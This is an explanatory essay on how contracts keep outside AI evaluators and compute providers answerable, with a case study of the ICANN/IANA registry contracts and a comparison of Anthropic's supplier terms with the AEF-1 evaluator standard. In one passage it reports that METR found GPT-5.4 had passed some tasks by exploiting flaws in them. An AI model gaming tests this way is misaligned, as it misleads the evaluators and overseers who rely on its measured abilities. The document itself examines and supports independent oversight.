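# How contracts hold outside AI evaluators and compute providers to account

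## What is outsourced, and how a contract can keep an operator answerable

Companies that develop large AI models rent much of the computing power they use to train and run them, and they invite outside organisations to test the models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Governments buy both services too. A compute provider is a company that rents out chips and data centres. An evaluator is an organisation that tests models or reviews a developer's safety practices. Both are operators, meaning outside parties that perform a service for a customer who wants to keep them answerable.

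Much of that accountability has to come from contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the field and proposes reforms, reports that standards for evaluators are young and that most evaluators work under confidential agreements they negotiate one at a time with the company whose model they test.

### The work, and why the customer cannot simply watch it

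OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what the developer of ChatGPT buys from evaluators. Outside teams run their own tests on early versions of a model, in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and deception. Some of them get versions with fewer safeguards, or can see the model's written reasoning. Where a test needs equipment that few outsiders have, evaluators review the company's method instead. For example, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and outsiders spent several weeks criticising the procedure. Subject experts also try a model on tasks from their own work and score how well it helps. Much testing is automated. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes repeatable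 tests that score each answer without direct human judgement, often by using a second language model as the marker.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred specialists work full-time in AI auditing. They guess, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit of a leading developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

Compute contracts are far larger. The law firm Mayer Brown reports in *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026) that they now routinely cover billions of dollars of capacity. They may run for years and set a minimum spend, or require the customer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused (known as take-or-pay). The customer's software often comes to depend on one provider's chips and networking, so switching providers takes serious engineering work.

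The result in an evaluator's report reveals little to the customer about how carefully the work was done. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, raised the budget in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures the length of task that a model can complete. Its estimate for the model GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in them. An evaluator with a smaller budget or no human reviewers would have reported a different number that looked just as precise, and the customer would have had to repeat much of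 the work to notice the problem.

Closer supervision of an outside evaluator can also make its results less reliable. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them.

A compute customer is better placed, because it can itself measure whether the chips it pays for are running. It is much less able to see who can access its stored models inside the data centre or what usage data the provider keeps.

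Economists who study public franchises call this kind of quality "observable but not verifiable." The customer can often tell that the work is bad but be unable to prove it to a court. *Contestable Licensing*, a paper that models repeated bidding for a franchise, starts from this assumption, which explains why a customer wants remedies that do not depend on proof.

### Three levers

Termination, which means ending the contract early, comes in two forms. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.403 Termination* (2026) covers both for federal purchases of commercial products and services.

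An agency can terminate a contract for cause only if the contractor has breached it, for example if an evaluator skipped agreed tests and did not run them after a warning. Under the federal rule, the agency must normally notify the contractor first and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the fault is late delivery. After termination, the agency's preferred remedy is to buy from someone else and charge the dismissed contractor for any extra cost.

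Termination for convenience lets a party end a contract without a breach, as when an AI company ends a lease because it has found a better provider. When the government ends a contract this way, it pays the contractor for the share of the work already done, plus any charges the contractor can show resulted from the termination. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.249-1 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price) (Short Form)* (1984), a model clause for simple fixed-price contracts, grants the right in a single sentence. It lets the government end the contract by written notice whenever doing so is in the government's interest. Private contracts can give the right to both parties, as in Anthropic's lease of computing capacity from SpaceX, which either side can end in 90 days.

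Re-selection means reopening the choice of operator at set intervals, as when an agency puts its testing contract out to bid every three years and lets the present evaluator compete. A World Bank note on franchising traces the idea to Chadwick, who separated competition within a field from competition for the field. Where only one firm can sensibly provide a service, several can still bid for the right to provide it. *Contestable Licensing* adds a reason why repeated bidding might raise quality as well as lower prices. An incumbent keeps its licence until a rival successfully contests it, so a firm has an incentive to do good work because it can then expect to hold the licence for longer.

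The standing objection to competitive bidding is that rivals rarely bid on equal terms, because the incumbent has trained staff and installed equipment that do not pass easily to a successor. Harold Demsetz proposed franchise bidding as an answer to natural monopoly in 1968, and Oliver Williamson and Victor Goldberg replied with the first detailed comparisons of what markets and regulation can each do (Crocker and Masten 1996). In *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, Williamson (1976) sought to separate the activities where markets work tolerably well from those where some form of regulation is unavoidable. AI services need to be sorted in the same way, mainly by how easily an operator can be replaced.

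Separating policy from operations means that the operator performing a service does not also set the rules it applies. When Scale AI, a company that tests models, announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, it described a division in which the government would create benchmarks and independent firms would run the tests. This arrangement prevents an operator from quietly lowering the standard, though the operator can still do the work badly. One contract for running an internet registry combines this lever with the other two.

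All three need supporting terms. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office to federal agencies, listed many of them for purchases of AI systems, and they carry over well to testing and computing:

- Performance measures, so that both sides know what counts as failure.
- Audit rights. The memo asked for contracts that let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter, using data that the vendor cannot see.
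- A transition plan, covering the format of the customer's data, who may keep using it and how it will move.
- A duty to help a successor. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.237-3 Continuity of Services* (1991) obliges a departing contractor to train its replacement and to supply up to 90 days of transition services after the contract expires, with its reasonable costs repaid and a limited profit on top.

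### When a threat to leave is credible

A right to dismiss changes an operator's behaviour only if the customer might plausibly use it. Take R as the monthly value of the service from a replacement and P as its monthly value from the present operator, each after subtracting the price. T is the number of months remaining. S is the switching cost, meaning everything the customer loses by changing operator. Exit fees are properly part of that cost, but the contract fixes them in advance, so they get their own term, E, and S covers the rest: migration and any gap in service. The threat is credible when

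(R − P) × T > S + E

The numbers in this example are invented. A compute provider's service was worth $10 million a month to a customer but has slipped to $7 million. A rival could deliver $9 million a month, so switching would gain the customer $2 million a month, or $48 million over the 24 months remaining. Leaving would cost $30 million, made up of $13 million for migration, $9 million for a month without service, and an $8 million exit fee. The customer should therefore leave, and the provider can work this out too. Had the provider kept its service at $10 million, the gain from switching would be negative and the threat to leave would disappear, as it should.

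| Invented case | Gain from leaving ($m) | Cost of leaving ($m) | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month gap, 24 months remaining | 48 | 30 | Yes |
| One-month gap, 12 months remaining | 24 | 30 | No |
| Ten-month gap, 24 months remaining | 48 | 111 | No |
| No replacement at all, 24 months remaining | −168 | 8 | No |

The threat weakens as a contract runs down, and in this example it disappears once 15 months remain. Re-selection restores it, because at the end of a term the exit fee is zero and a full new contract term lies ahead. Termination for cause also helps. With 12 months remaining, a customer that can prove a breach, charge the provider for the migration and avoid the exit fee faces a cost of only $9 million against a gain of $24 million. But a breach is hard to prove, for the reasons above.

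The operator does its own sum. It complies when

C < p × L

where C is what compliance costs it, L is what it loses if dismissed, and p is the probability that cutting corners gets it dismissed. (Strictly, p is the rise in that probability. An operator that expects dismissal whatever it does has no reason to behave.) Suppose that proper service costs the same provider an extra $12 million over the remaining two years. It expects $48 million of profit from the contract, less the $8 million exit fee it would collect on the way out, so L is $40 million. If p is 0.4, the expected loss is $16 million and the provider complies. Take away the customer's audit rights, so that it catches poor service half as often, and p falls to 0.2. The expected loss is then $8 million, and cutting corners pays.

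An exit fee therefore lowers the operator's expected loss in two ways, by making the customer slower to leave and by reducing what the operator loses if the customer does. Scarcity has a similar double effect. A provider with other customers waiting for the same chips can rent them out again within weeks. If that reduces L to $10 million, the expected loss at the original p of 0.4 is only $4 million.

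Without a replacement, a customer who leaves gives up $7 million a month and gets nothing in return, a loss of $168 million before any fee. No sensible customer would do that, so p falls to roughly zero, and p × L falls with it, however large L is. Re-selection fails for the same reason, because an auction with only one bidder just renews the contract. The contract can still separate policy from operations and let the customer write the rules, but if the operator ignores one, the customer's contractual response is again a threat to leave.

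An operator in this position is a sole-source operator, meaning that the customer has no adequate replacement for it within the time the customer can wait. In the example with 24 months remaining, a three-month gap cancels the whole gain from switching, so a rival that needs three months or more to start is not an adequate replacement. Customers that buy computing capacity face this risk. Mayer Brown warned in June 2026 that a customer which loses committed capacity may be unable to replace it on comparable terms within a commercially reasonable time, though the firm does not expect the scarcity to be permanent.

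### Why an evaluator differs from a compute provider

A compute provider should serve its customer. If the customer is unhappy with the service, the provider has usually done something wrong, so giving the customer the right to dismiss it easily encourages it to serve the customer well.

An evaluator paid or given access by the company whose model it tests must sometimes displease that company. Its findings also matter to people outside the contract, such as users, insurers and regulators, who cannot fire the evaluator and may never see the contract's terms. The second condition still describes the evaluator's incentives, but the company may now punish it for candour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unwelcome finding raises the chance of losing the client by 0.4, and that the client is worth $2 million to the evaluator. Publishing the finding then has an expected cost of $800,000.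 That cost rises as the client's right to leave gets stronger.

OpenAI states that it never makes payment depend on the results of an assessment. This removes the most direct form of pressure, but Brundage and colleagues think it insufficient, because an evaluator may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Even an unpaid evaluator can lose access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues argue mostly from incentives and from the record of financial auditing, where they think competition for clients led to rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis. They do not document an AI evaluator that changed a finding to keep a client, and confidential contracts would make such a case hard to find.

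The risk in letting a customer dismiss an evaluator depends on who the customer is. A government agency that hires an evaluator to test a model it may buy generally wants to hear bad news, and it can use termination and re-selection much as a compute customer would. When the developer is the customer, termination for cause is still reasonable, since an evaluator that leaks secrets or skips agreed tests should lose the work. Termination for convenience and quiet non-renewal are more dangerous, because the developer need not give a reason, and an outsider cannot tell whether it dismissed the evaluator for being careless or for being honest.

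The third lever, setting the policy, also works differently for evaluators. A compute customer can safely set the policy and leave the provider to carry it out, but a developer that does the same for its own evaluation decides what it will be tested on. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of confirming a company's chosen approach. Someone other than the paying customer therefore has to set the rules for an evaluation, whether that is the evaluator itself, a standards body or a government.

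## The internet registry contract: all three levers in one document

From 2000 to 2016 the United States government contracted the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, to keep the internet's central registries. The contract was with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, and covered work known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions. By 2012 the government could let the contract lapse at fixed dates, had put it out to tender, and had barred registry staff from making policy. NTIA gave up its role in 2016, and a subsidiary of ICANN has since run the registry of names under a contract with its parent.

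### What the operator did

Computers can exchange messages only if they agree on what each name, address and code refers to, so somebody has to keep the master lists. This began as one person's informal work, according to SSAC's *SAC067*, a history by ICANN's security committee. The University of Southern California then did it under a military research contract, and when that contract neared its end in 1999 the government looked for a lasting arrangement. There are three main lists:

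- Names. The root zone is the file at the top of the domain name system. For every ending, such as .com or .fr, it records which computers can look up the names under that ending. ICANN received requests to change these records and checked them against policy.
- Numbers. ICANN handed out large blocks of internet addresses to five regional registries, which passed them on to network operators.
- Protocol parameters. Internet software relies on agreed codes, for instance the port number that marks traffic as email. ICANN assigned the codes and published them.

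ICANN processed each request to change the root zone, NTIA authorised it, and the company Verisign edited the file. Hedlund (2012), an ICANN vice president writing to the government's contracting officer, put the volume at about 30 requests a month, at least 95% of them for country-code domains such as .fr. The workload was light, but a wrong entry could make a country's websites unreachable. Whoever processed a request also had some power over the country that made it.

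ICANN also hosted the committees that make policy for domain names, including the rules for creating new endings, so it both helped to write the rules and applied them.

### The 2012 contract, clause by clause

NTIA's *IANA Functions Contract*, a page that lists every contract and amendment, shows that ICANN held contracts from 2000, 2001, 2003 and 2006 before the 2012 contract. NTIA awarded the 2006 contract without competing bids ("sole source"), according to its *Domain Names*.

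The 2012 contract was more demanding. NTIA had published most of its clauses in a 2011 tender, *SA1301-12-RP-IANA Amendment 0001*. ICANN's *Overview of IANA Functions Contract* shows that the signed version kept the clauses' subjects and nearly all of their numbering.

The contract ran for three years from October 2012, and two two-year options could extend it to 2019. ICANN's chief executive called it the longest IANA contract the organisation had ever had, according to TheDomains' *ICANN Awarded Renewal of IANA Contract by US Department of Commerce* (2012). NTIA alone decided whether to use the options and could decline one without proving breach, so they worked like a right to terminate for convenience, but only on set dates. In August 2015, the US Department of Commerce's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2015) replaced the two options with three, of one, one and two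 years. The final date stayed the same, but NTIA gained one more date on which it could end the contract.

The contract price was zero. ICANN could charge registry users only at cost and with the government's approval. The operator had to be an American-owned firm or university that did the main work in the United States.

Clause C.2.5 separated policy from operations by requiring the operator to ensure that designated registry staff would not "initiate, advance, or advocate any policy development" related to the functions. Staff could still answer requests for information and ask for guidance on how to apply a rule. Clause C.8.2 barred the operator from making material changes to policies that the relevant bodies had developed.

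This broke with past practice. Hedlund's letter describes two documents, written by registry staff in 1994 and 1997, that still guided decisions about who should run a country's domain.

The letter also shows the two sides bargaining over the scope of C.2.5. The contracting officer asked ICANN to confirm that registry staff would coordinate any document they wrote for ICANN's board with the affected groups. ICANN confirmed this only for documents that initiated, advanced or advocated policy. Its answer assumed that staff might still write such documents, although the clause appeared to forbid them.

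C.2.5 also applied only to the registry staff, and ICANN as a whole went on hosting policy work. As a result, ICANN, as the operator, had to document that it had followed its own policy process before recommending a new generic ending (one like .com that belongs to no country).

The reporting and audit duties were heavy for 30 requests a month. ICANN owed NTIA, among other things:

- a monthly report on performance, plus published results against agreed standards
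- a monthly public audit of every request to change the root zone, naming the policy behind each approval or refusal
- an annual security audit by an outside firm
- an annual survey of the registries and others that used the service
- a conflict-of-interest officer and a published report on compliance

NTIA's representative also had to approve reports before publication, and the government could inspect the premises. Registry work suits this kind of oversight because an outsider can count how many requests the operator processed correctly and on time. The duties had some effect. IANA lists a series of public consultations that ICANN held between October 2012 and mid-2013 because the contract required them.

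The government had the right to move the registries to a successor, and clause C.7.3 required ICANN to plan for that. Within 18 months ICANN had to submit a plan for handing over each function, and then review it every year. ICANN met the deadline with its *Plan for Transition to Successor Contractor* (2014). In ICANN's *Transition to successor contractor*, a community group drafting the later arrangements called the plan "extremely high level" and found that it lacked the operational details needed to carry out a handover.

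### The tender of 2011–12

NTIA consulted the public twice in 2011. *Implementation Roadmap Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) Functions Contract*, a slide deck by an NTIA official (Harris, 2012), calls this the first comprehensive review of the contract since 2000. NTIA then invited bids on 10 November, due by 19 December.

In March 2012 NTIA cancelled the tender because, according to its *Notice*, no proposal had met the requirements that the global community had asked for. The *Notice* listed requirements that NTIA had added after the consultations, including a "structural separation" of policymaking from implementation and a company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. It did not identify which ones the bids had missed.

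NTIA did not name the bidders either, and outside accounts differ on how many there were. Ermert (2012), in *US Government Re-Issues Call For Bids To Manage Internet Root Zone*, reported that many people believed ICANN was the only one. Corwin, in *NTIA*, an industry commentary, referred to "one of the applicants" that had not met the requirements, which implies at least two. NTIA's wording fits either account.

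The cancellation embarrassed ICANN, which was about to open a public meeting, but ICANN kept the work because NTIA extended the old contract to 30 September 2012. Corwin pointed out that it was odd for an organisation that had failed to qualify for the job to keep doing it.

NTIA reissued the tender on 16 April. ICANN (2012) submitted a new bid at the end of May, the contracting officer questioned it clause by clause in June, and NTIA announced the award on 2 July. Harris attributes ICANN's success mainly to its proposal meeting the community's requirements. NTIA called the process open and competitive, but Brunner-Williams (2014), a participant in the debates over internet governance, wrote in the message *Contracts, what problems we are solving* that ICANN, the incumbent, was the only bidder in this second round. The message is not fully reliable, since it gives the maximum term as five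 years when it was seven, but no evidence of a rival bid has surfaced.

Nobody else competed with ICANN for the contract. In a mailing-list message after the award, Brunner-Williams disputed the explanation that only ICANN had the specialised knowledge, and named two American companies that could have made a serious bid. Verisign already edited the root zone, and NeuStar ran the .us domain and administered North America's telephone numbering plan. On this account, Verisign did not want more attention from competition regulators for a contract worth so little. NeuStar had good reason not to challenge ICANN, because it had applications pending for new domain endings and ICANN was running that application round.

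This is one observer's reading, and neither company's reasons are on record. If it is right, the incumbent's role in policy both created a conflict of interest and discouraged rivals, so the weak separation between policy and operations made the tender less competitive. The nationality rule further reduced the number of potential bidders. Neylon (2012), in *ICANN Wins IANA Contract Bid*, noted that the European Union had already objected to that rule.

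### Since 2016: ICANN contracts with its own subsidiary

In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand its supervisory role to the internet's users, companies, engineers and governments, known as the multistakeholder community. The three groups that relied on the registries each wrote a plan, and the IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group combined them in its *Proposal to Transition the Stewardship of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority* (2015). The work overran, so in August 2015 NTIA used its option to extend the contract for a year (Digital Watch, *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*). The contract expired on 1 October 2016, according to a notice quoted in Leslie's *Thanks, and congratulations!* (2016).

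Domain names were the hardest case, because the community that makes naming policy works through ICANN's own committees and had no separate organisation that could hire an operator. The community proposed that ICANN create a subsidiary, which became Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), and contract with it. ICANN replaced NTIA as the customer. The community chose to abolish NTIA's task of authorising each change to the root zone.

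Two new bodies watch PTI. The Customer Standing Committee monitors its performance on behalf of the registries that use the service. The IANA Naming Function Review is a broader inquiry, which ICANN's board must convene at least every five years.

An early community draft, hosted by ICANN, included rebidding both at regular intervals and as a penalty for poor service. The final contract, ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016), does not provide for regular rebidding. PTI's term lasts five years and renews automatically for further five-year terms unless ICANN follows a set procedure to stop it, so the contract can continue indefinitely. Brunner-Williams had argued in 2014 that anyone who wanted to remove either the finite term or the competitive bidding should have to explain why.

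Moving the naming function to another operator would go roughly as follows:

1. A registry complains to PTI, first to its staff and then to its management, which must inform the Customer Standing Committee. The registry can also go to ICANN's ombudsman.
2. If the complaint remains unresolved, the committee can investigate whether PTI has a persistent or systemic problem, and PTI must then follow an agreed remedial procedure. The registry can separately ask for mediation and, in some cases, an independent review.
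3. A function review, either periodic or special, can recommend changes to the contract. It can also recommend that ICANN decline to renew it, or that a separation process should begin.
4. In a separation process, a dedicated working group can recommend ending the contract.
5. The recommendation needs approval under ICANN's bylaws, and ICANN's board must agree before a termination or refusal to renew takes effect. A refusal to renew also requires at least twelve months' notice.
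6. PTI must then supply staff and expertise to help the successor, following a published transition plan that it reviews every year.

This process is slow, but each stage gives PTI a chance to correct the problem, and a botched transfer could disrupt the whole domain name system.

No review has led to a change of operator. ICANN's board convened the first in September 2018, and PTI was still running the naming function when the second began, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*. In a 2025 draft circulated on an ICANN mailing list, the second review team proposed removing from PTI's contract certain policy details about DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that protects domain records from forgery. The team rated the change low priority and allowed a year to make it after board approval. The change is housekeeping, but it concerns the line between policy and operations,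 because a contract for running the registry is an awkward place to set policy. The team also struggled to find an authoritative source to cite for the policy.

### Does separation hold when the policy body owns the operator?

PTI's 2016 contract keeps the ban in C.2.5 but loosens its wording. The 2011 tender barred registry staff from initiating, advancing or advocating policy. The 2016 contract bars them only from doing so publicly, and it lets them publish comments on policy documents if the main purpose is to share practical experience. Allowing such comments is sensible, since the people who process requests know which rules cause trouble. But limiting the ban to public advocacy leaves room for private advocacy inside the ICANN group.

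A larger difficulty is that the ban stops PTI's staff from pushing policy on ICANN but doesn't address pressure from ICANN on PTI. ICANN is PTI's sole member and can elect a majority of its directors. It also supplies PTI's money, equipment and staff, some of whom are on secondment. Both parties list the same suite in a Los Angeles office building as their address for formal notices.

A policy body could use its control of the registry to get its way in other disputes. Brunner-Williams alleged that ICANN had done this before 2012, delaying updates to country-code records to extract commitments from foreign governments. Several terms in PTI's contract would make such pressure harder. PTI must apply documented policies neutrally. It must keep serving a registry in a contractual dispute with ICANN, and it may not make service depend on the registry signing any agreement with PTI or a third party.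 It must also publish a monthly list of root-zone requests with their status, so a registry whose request had stalled could point to the public record.

These terms are useful, but they restrain the same company that is entitled to enforce the contract. The contract expressly gives third parties no rights, so an affected registry would have to rely on the complaints process or ICANN's bylaws.

The 2015 proposal defended the structure by arguing that a separate subsidiary would keep ICANN's oversight independent of the operator. It also offered the reassurance that the change was minimal and the same team would continue in the same role. Both claims can be true only if legal separation matters more than the day-to-day relationship, and there is little reason to think it does while one party pays the other's staff.

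The subsidiary does make the function easier to detach. PTI has its own budget, contract and transition plan, and the proposal called for staff, data and know-how to move into it. The contract even mentions that ICANN might divest PTI. A future customer could therefore take over the whole organisation instead of training a new one, which would make switching much easier. How well this would work depends on whether the seconded staff would go too.

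### The numbers and protocol communities

The other two groups did not need a subsidiary because they already had their own organisations outside ICANN. The addresses group had the five regional registries, and the protocol parameters group had the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body of engineers that writes the internet's technical standards.

| | Names | Numbers | Protocol parameters |
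|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes policy | Committees within ICANN | The regional registries' communities | The IETF |
| Who hires the operator | ICANN, which owns PTI | The five regional registries, which hire ICANN | The IETF, which has an agreement with ICANN |
| Who watches performance | Customer Standing Committee and periodic reviews | A review committee with members from each region | The IETF and its architecture board |
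| Who can choose a new operator | ICANN, after a review and with its board's approval | The regional registries | The IETF |

Here the policymaker and the operator are separate organisations, and neither owns the other. For addresses, this was already true well before 2016. NRO's *The NTIA IANA Functions Contract 2000*, a summary by the regional registries' joint body, notes that NTIA had no defined role in making policy on numbers and that the transition would largely preserve this arrangement.

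Under the 2015 proposal, accountability depends mostly on each community's right to select a new operator. For numbers and protocols, a customer holds that right and can use it without ICANN's consent, but for names, ICANN's board makes the final decision.

Both communities also prepared for a possible change of operator. The regional registries wanted someone other than the operator to own the IANA trademarks and the iana.org web address. They suggested the IETF Trust, and PTI's 2016 contract shows that ICANN now licenses the rights from that trust. Without this, a dismissed operator could have kept the name and address that everyone uses to find the registries. The IETF asked ICANN to keep honouring the duty in C.7.3 to plan for a successor. All three communities said they were satisfied with the service, so these steps were precautions against future disputes.

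### Was the threat to leave ever credible?

ICANN held every contract from 2000 to 2016, so re-selection never changed the operator. Only one of those contracts is known to have followed an open tender. The tender may still have been useful, since an operator that fears replacement may perform well enough to avoid it.

The argument that fear of losing the contract was enough rests mainly on 2012. NTIA publicly rejected the incumbent, kept its new requirements, and four months later had a bid that it judged to meet them. Brunner-Williams did not expect another company to win, but still thought the exercise was useful because it established that the registry work could be separated from ICANN's policy role, made ICANN aware of long-standing faults, and gave possible rivals three years' notice of the next opportunity. BTW Media's *NTIA's IANA contract as a source of discipline* argues more broadly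 that the contract worked largely by anticipation, because ICANN knew that one identifiable customer could demand particular reports and would later decide whether to extend the term.

Some opponents of the 2016 transition valued the contract for the same reason. *Time Is Running Out*, a paper from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, warned that NTIA would lose its ability to secure changes once the contract expired, and urged the government to be ready to extend it.

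But ICANN had no visible successor. The most likely American rivals did not bid in the second round, foreign ones were ineligible, and ICANN's handover plan lacked the detail needed to carry it out. When NTIA found ICANN's first bid inadequate, it had to ask ICANN to carry on. A threat to switch is credible only when the customer would gain more from a replacement than it would lose in switching. By that test, NTIA's threat to dismiss ICANN was weak throughout.

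NTIA probably got its way in 2012 because it did not need to threaten dismissal. It could withhold the new contract while ICANN kept working under the old one, which caused the government very little trouble and left ICANN with a few months' security and a public rebuke. ICANN had other reasons to give way. Neylon noted that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and others were trying to gain a role in running the registries, and ICANN would have been more exposed to them without American backing. NTIA's leverage therefore came more from ICANN's need for its approval than from any alternative operator.

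That kind of leverage helps improve the terms of a new contract. It would have helped much less if service had collapsed mid-term, because NTIA would then have needed a working replacement. Service never collapsed, so the contract was never tested under those conditions, which would have been the hardest for it.

A threat to move the naming function away from ICANN is less credible now than it was in 2012. There is no regular tender at which to withhold approval, and ICANN's board would have to vote to dismiss ICANN's own subsidiary. Verisign, the company best placed to take over, also has closer ties to ICANN than it did then. It used to edit the root zone under an agreement with the US government, but since 2016 it has done so under a contract with ICANN.

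## Evaluator contracts: a lab's standard supplier terms against the AEF-1 standard

The contract for the internet registries is public, but evaluators' contracts are mostly confidential. The nearest public guide to a developer's opening position is therefore its standard terms for suppliers. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) sets out such terms for services that outside contractors provide to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It took effect on 18 June 2024, and the same version was still on Anthropic's website in June 2026.

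It is not publicly known whether any evaluator has signed these terms. An evaluator might negotiate a separate contract, or accept the standard terms and change some of them in the statement of work, the document that describes a particular job. Such a change takes effect only if the statement of work names the term it replaces.

### What the supplier terms give Anthropic

Clause 11.C lets Anthropic end the agreement for convenience by written notice, and an email is enough. The contractor has no matching right. Clause 11.D makes the termination immediate unless the notice sets a later date. The contractor must stop work, hand over everything it has produced, finished or not, and return or destroy any material belonging to Anthropic. Anthropic then pays for the share of the job already done. These terms would be unremarkable for a caterer or a web designer, and they resemble the US government's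 right to terminate for convenience.

The grounds for termination for cause are also wide. A contractor has 30 days to fix most material breaches, but no time if it breaches the confidentiality or insurance terms or the warranties in section 8. In clause 8.B, the contractor warrants that its work will be of professional quality and that it has "no actual or potential conflicts of interest". An evaluator that also tests a competitor's models arguably has a potential conflict. The clause protects Anthropic against a contractor with divided loyalties, but it does little about an evaluator's dependence on Anthropic, which outsiders have more reason to worry about.

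Anthropic owns any intellectual property the contractor creates or discovers in connection with the work (clause 4.C). An evaluator keeps the tests it wrote beforehand, but Anthropic would own any test written for the job, and the evaluator would need permission to reuse it on a rival's model. Clause 6.A makes the deliverables Anthropic's confidential information, so the evaluator could show its report on Claude only to staff and advisers who need it, or to a court or government authority that compels disclosure. It would also need consent to share the material with another language model developer, which matters if it uses a rival's model to mark answers.

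Clause 6.D requires each side to get the other's written approval before making any public statement about the agreement. Without the lab's approval, an evaluator bound by this clause could not tell readers who had paid for its work.

Under the liability terms, a contractor can owe Anthropic more for breaching confidentiality than for testing poorly. Clause 10 caps what either side can owe the other at the total fees and rules out claims for lost profits, but neither limit applies to a breach of confidentiality. Under the indemnity in section 9, the contractor must also cover, without a cap, claims that third parties bring against Anthropic, to the extent that they arise from the contractor's negligence or breach of warranty. This uncapped liability gives a contractor a strong reason to be careful, but a small non-profit evaluator could hardly bear the risk. As in PTI's contract, outsiders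 get no rights of their own.

### What evaluators ask for

AEF-1 is a standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its subject as the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to develop the standard, has published an account of how it applies it:

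- It asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety training or filters. If it thinks its access was inadequate, its public report includes a warning.
- It sometimes accepts money to cover the cost of an assessment, never on condition of a particular result, and discloses whether it did.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its reports.
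- Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal. They cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers if the cuts materially affect its conclusions.

An evaluator that signed Anthropic's supplier form unaltered could not follow these practices, because it would have no right to publish its report or even disclose its funding. SecureBio states that it follows them in every assessment, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists it among Anthropic's evaluation partners. Anthropic has therefore probably agreed to different terms with SecureBio.

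AEF-1 binds a developer only if the developer agrees to it, and outsiders have trouble checking whether a contract complies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which uses the standard to compare evaluation projects, had to infer independence from observable signs because the contract terms were undisclosed.

Brundage and colleagues pay more attention to testers' careers and finances. They would require disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

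Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that cooling-off periods reduce the temptation to soften a finding in the hope of a job, but also make evaluators harder to recruit, which is a drawback in a field with so few specialists. They expect proportionate disclosure to be more practical than excluding everyone with past ties to a developer.

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in November 2025. The excerpts call the tester a "Supplier", which suggests that OpenAI adapted an ordinary supplier contract. The main change lets the tester use its work for non-commercial research and publication, though OpenAI must first approve each publication in writing. Anything learned from an unreleased model is confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt that requires approval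 does not limit the reasons for refusing it.

| | Anthropic's supplier form | OpenAI's published terms | AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it | Proposals of Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early dismissal | Anthropic can dismiss at once, without a reason | No clause published | No rule listed | Standard terms to prevent shopping for auditors |
| Use of results | Anthropic owns new work | Tester may use it for non-commercial research | Evaluator controls analysis and write-up | Auditor can define measures and criteria |
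| Publication | Needs Anthropic's consent | Needs OpenAI's written approval | Evaluator publishes after the developer has seen the report | Public summary or redacted report, with the full version for the board |
| Conflicts of interest | Contractor warrants that it has none | Not covered in the excerpts | Evaluator discloses them | Mandatory financial disclosure and cooling-off periods |
| Payment | Only for work that Anthropic accepts | Never depends on results | Never depends on results, and evaluator discloses it | Explore alternatives to payment by the developer |

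The payment terms in Anthropic's form let Anthropic inspect work before accepting it but set no test for acceptance. Unless the statement of work supplies one, a developer could delay paying for a report it disliked without formally making the fee depend on the result.

### The terms evaluators obtained in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar commitment days later. The promises concerned embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices with access to its internal systems. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people who knew of the negotiations, that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its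 discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones.

An evaluator that wanted to enforce Amodei's public promise would need to get it written into its contract, because Anthropic's supplier form excludes any remedy based on statements outside the agreement.

METR got better terms. According to Clubic, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would have no veto over the publications of a six-person METR team in its offices. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can tell the public if it considers the cuts excessive. These terms are close to the AEF-1 practices that SecureBio describes.

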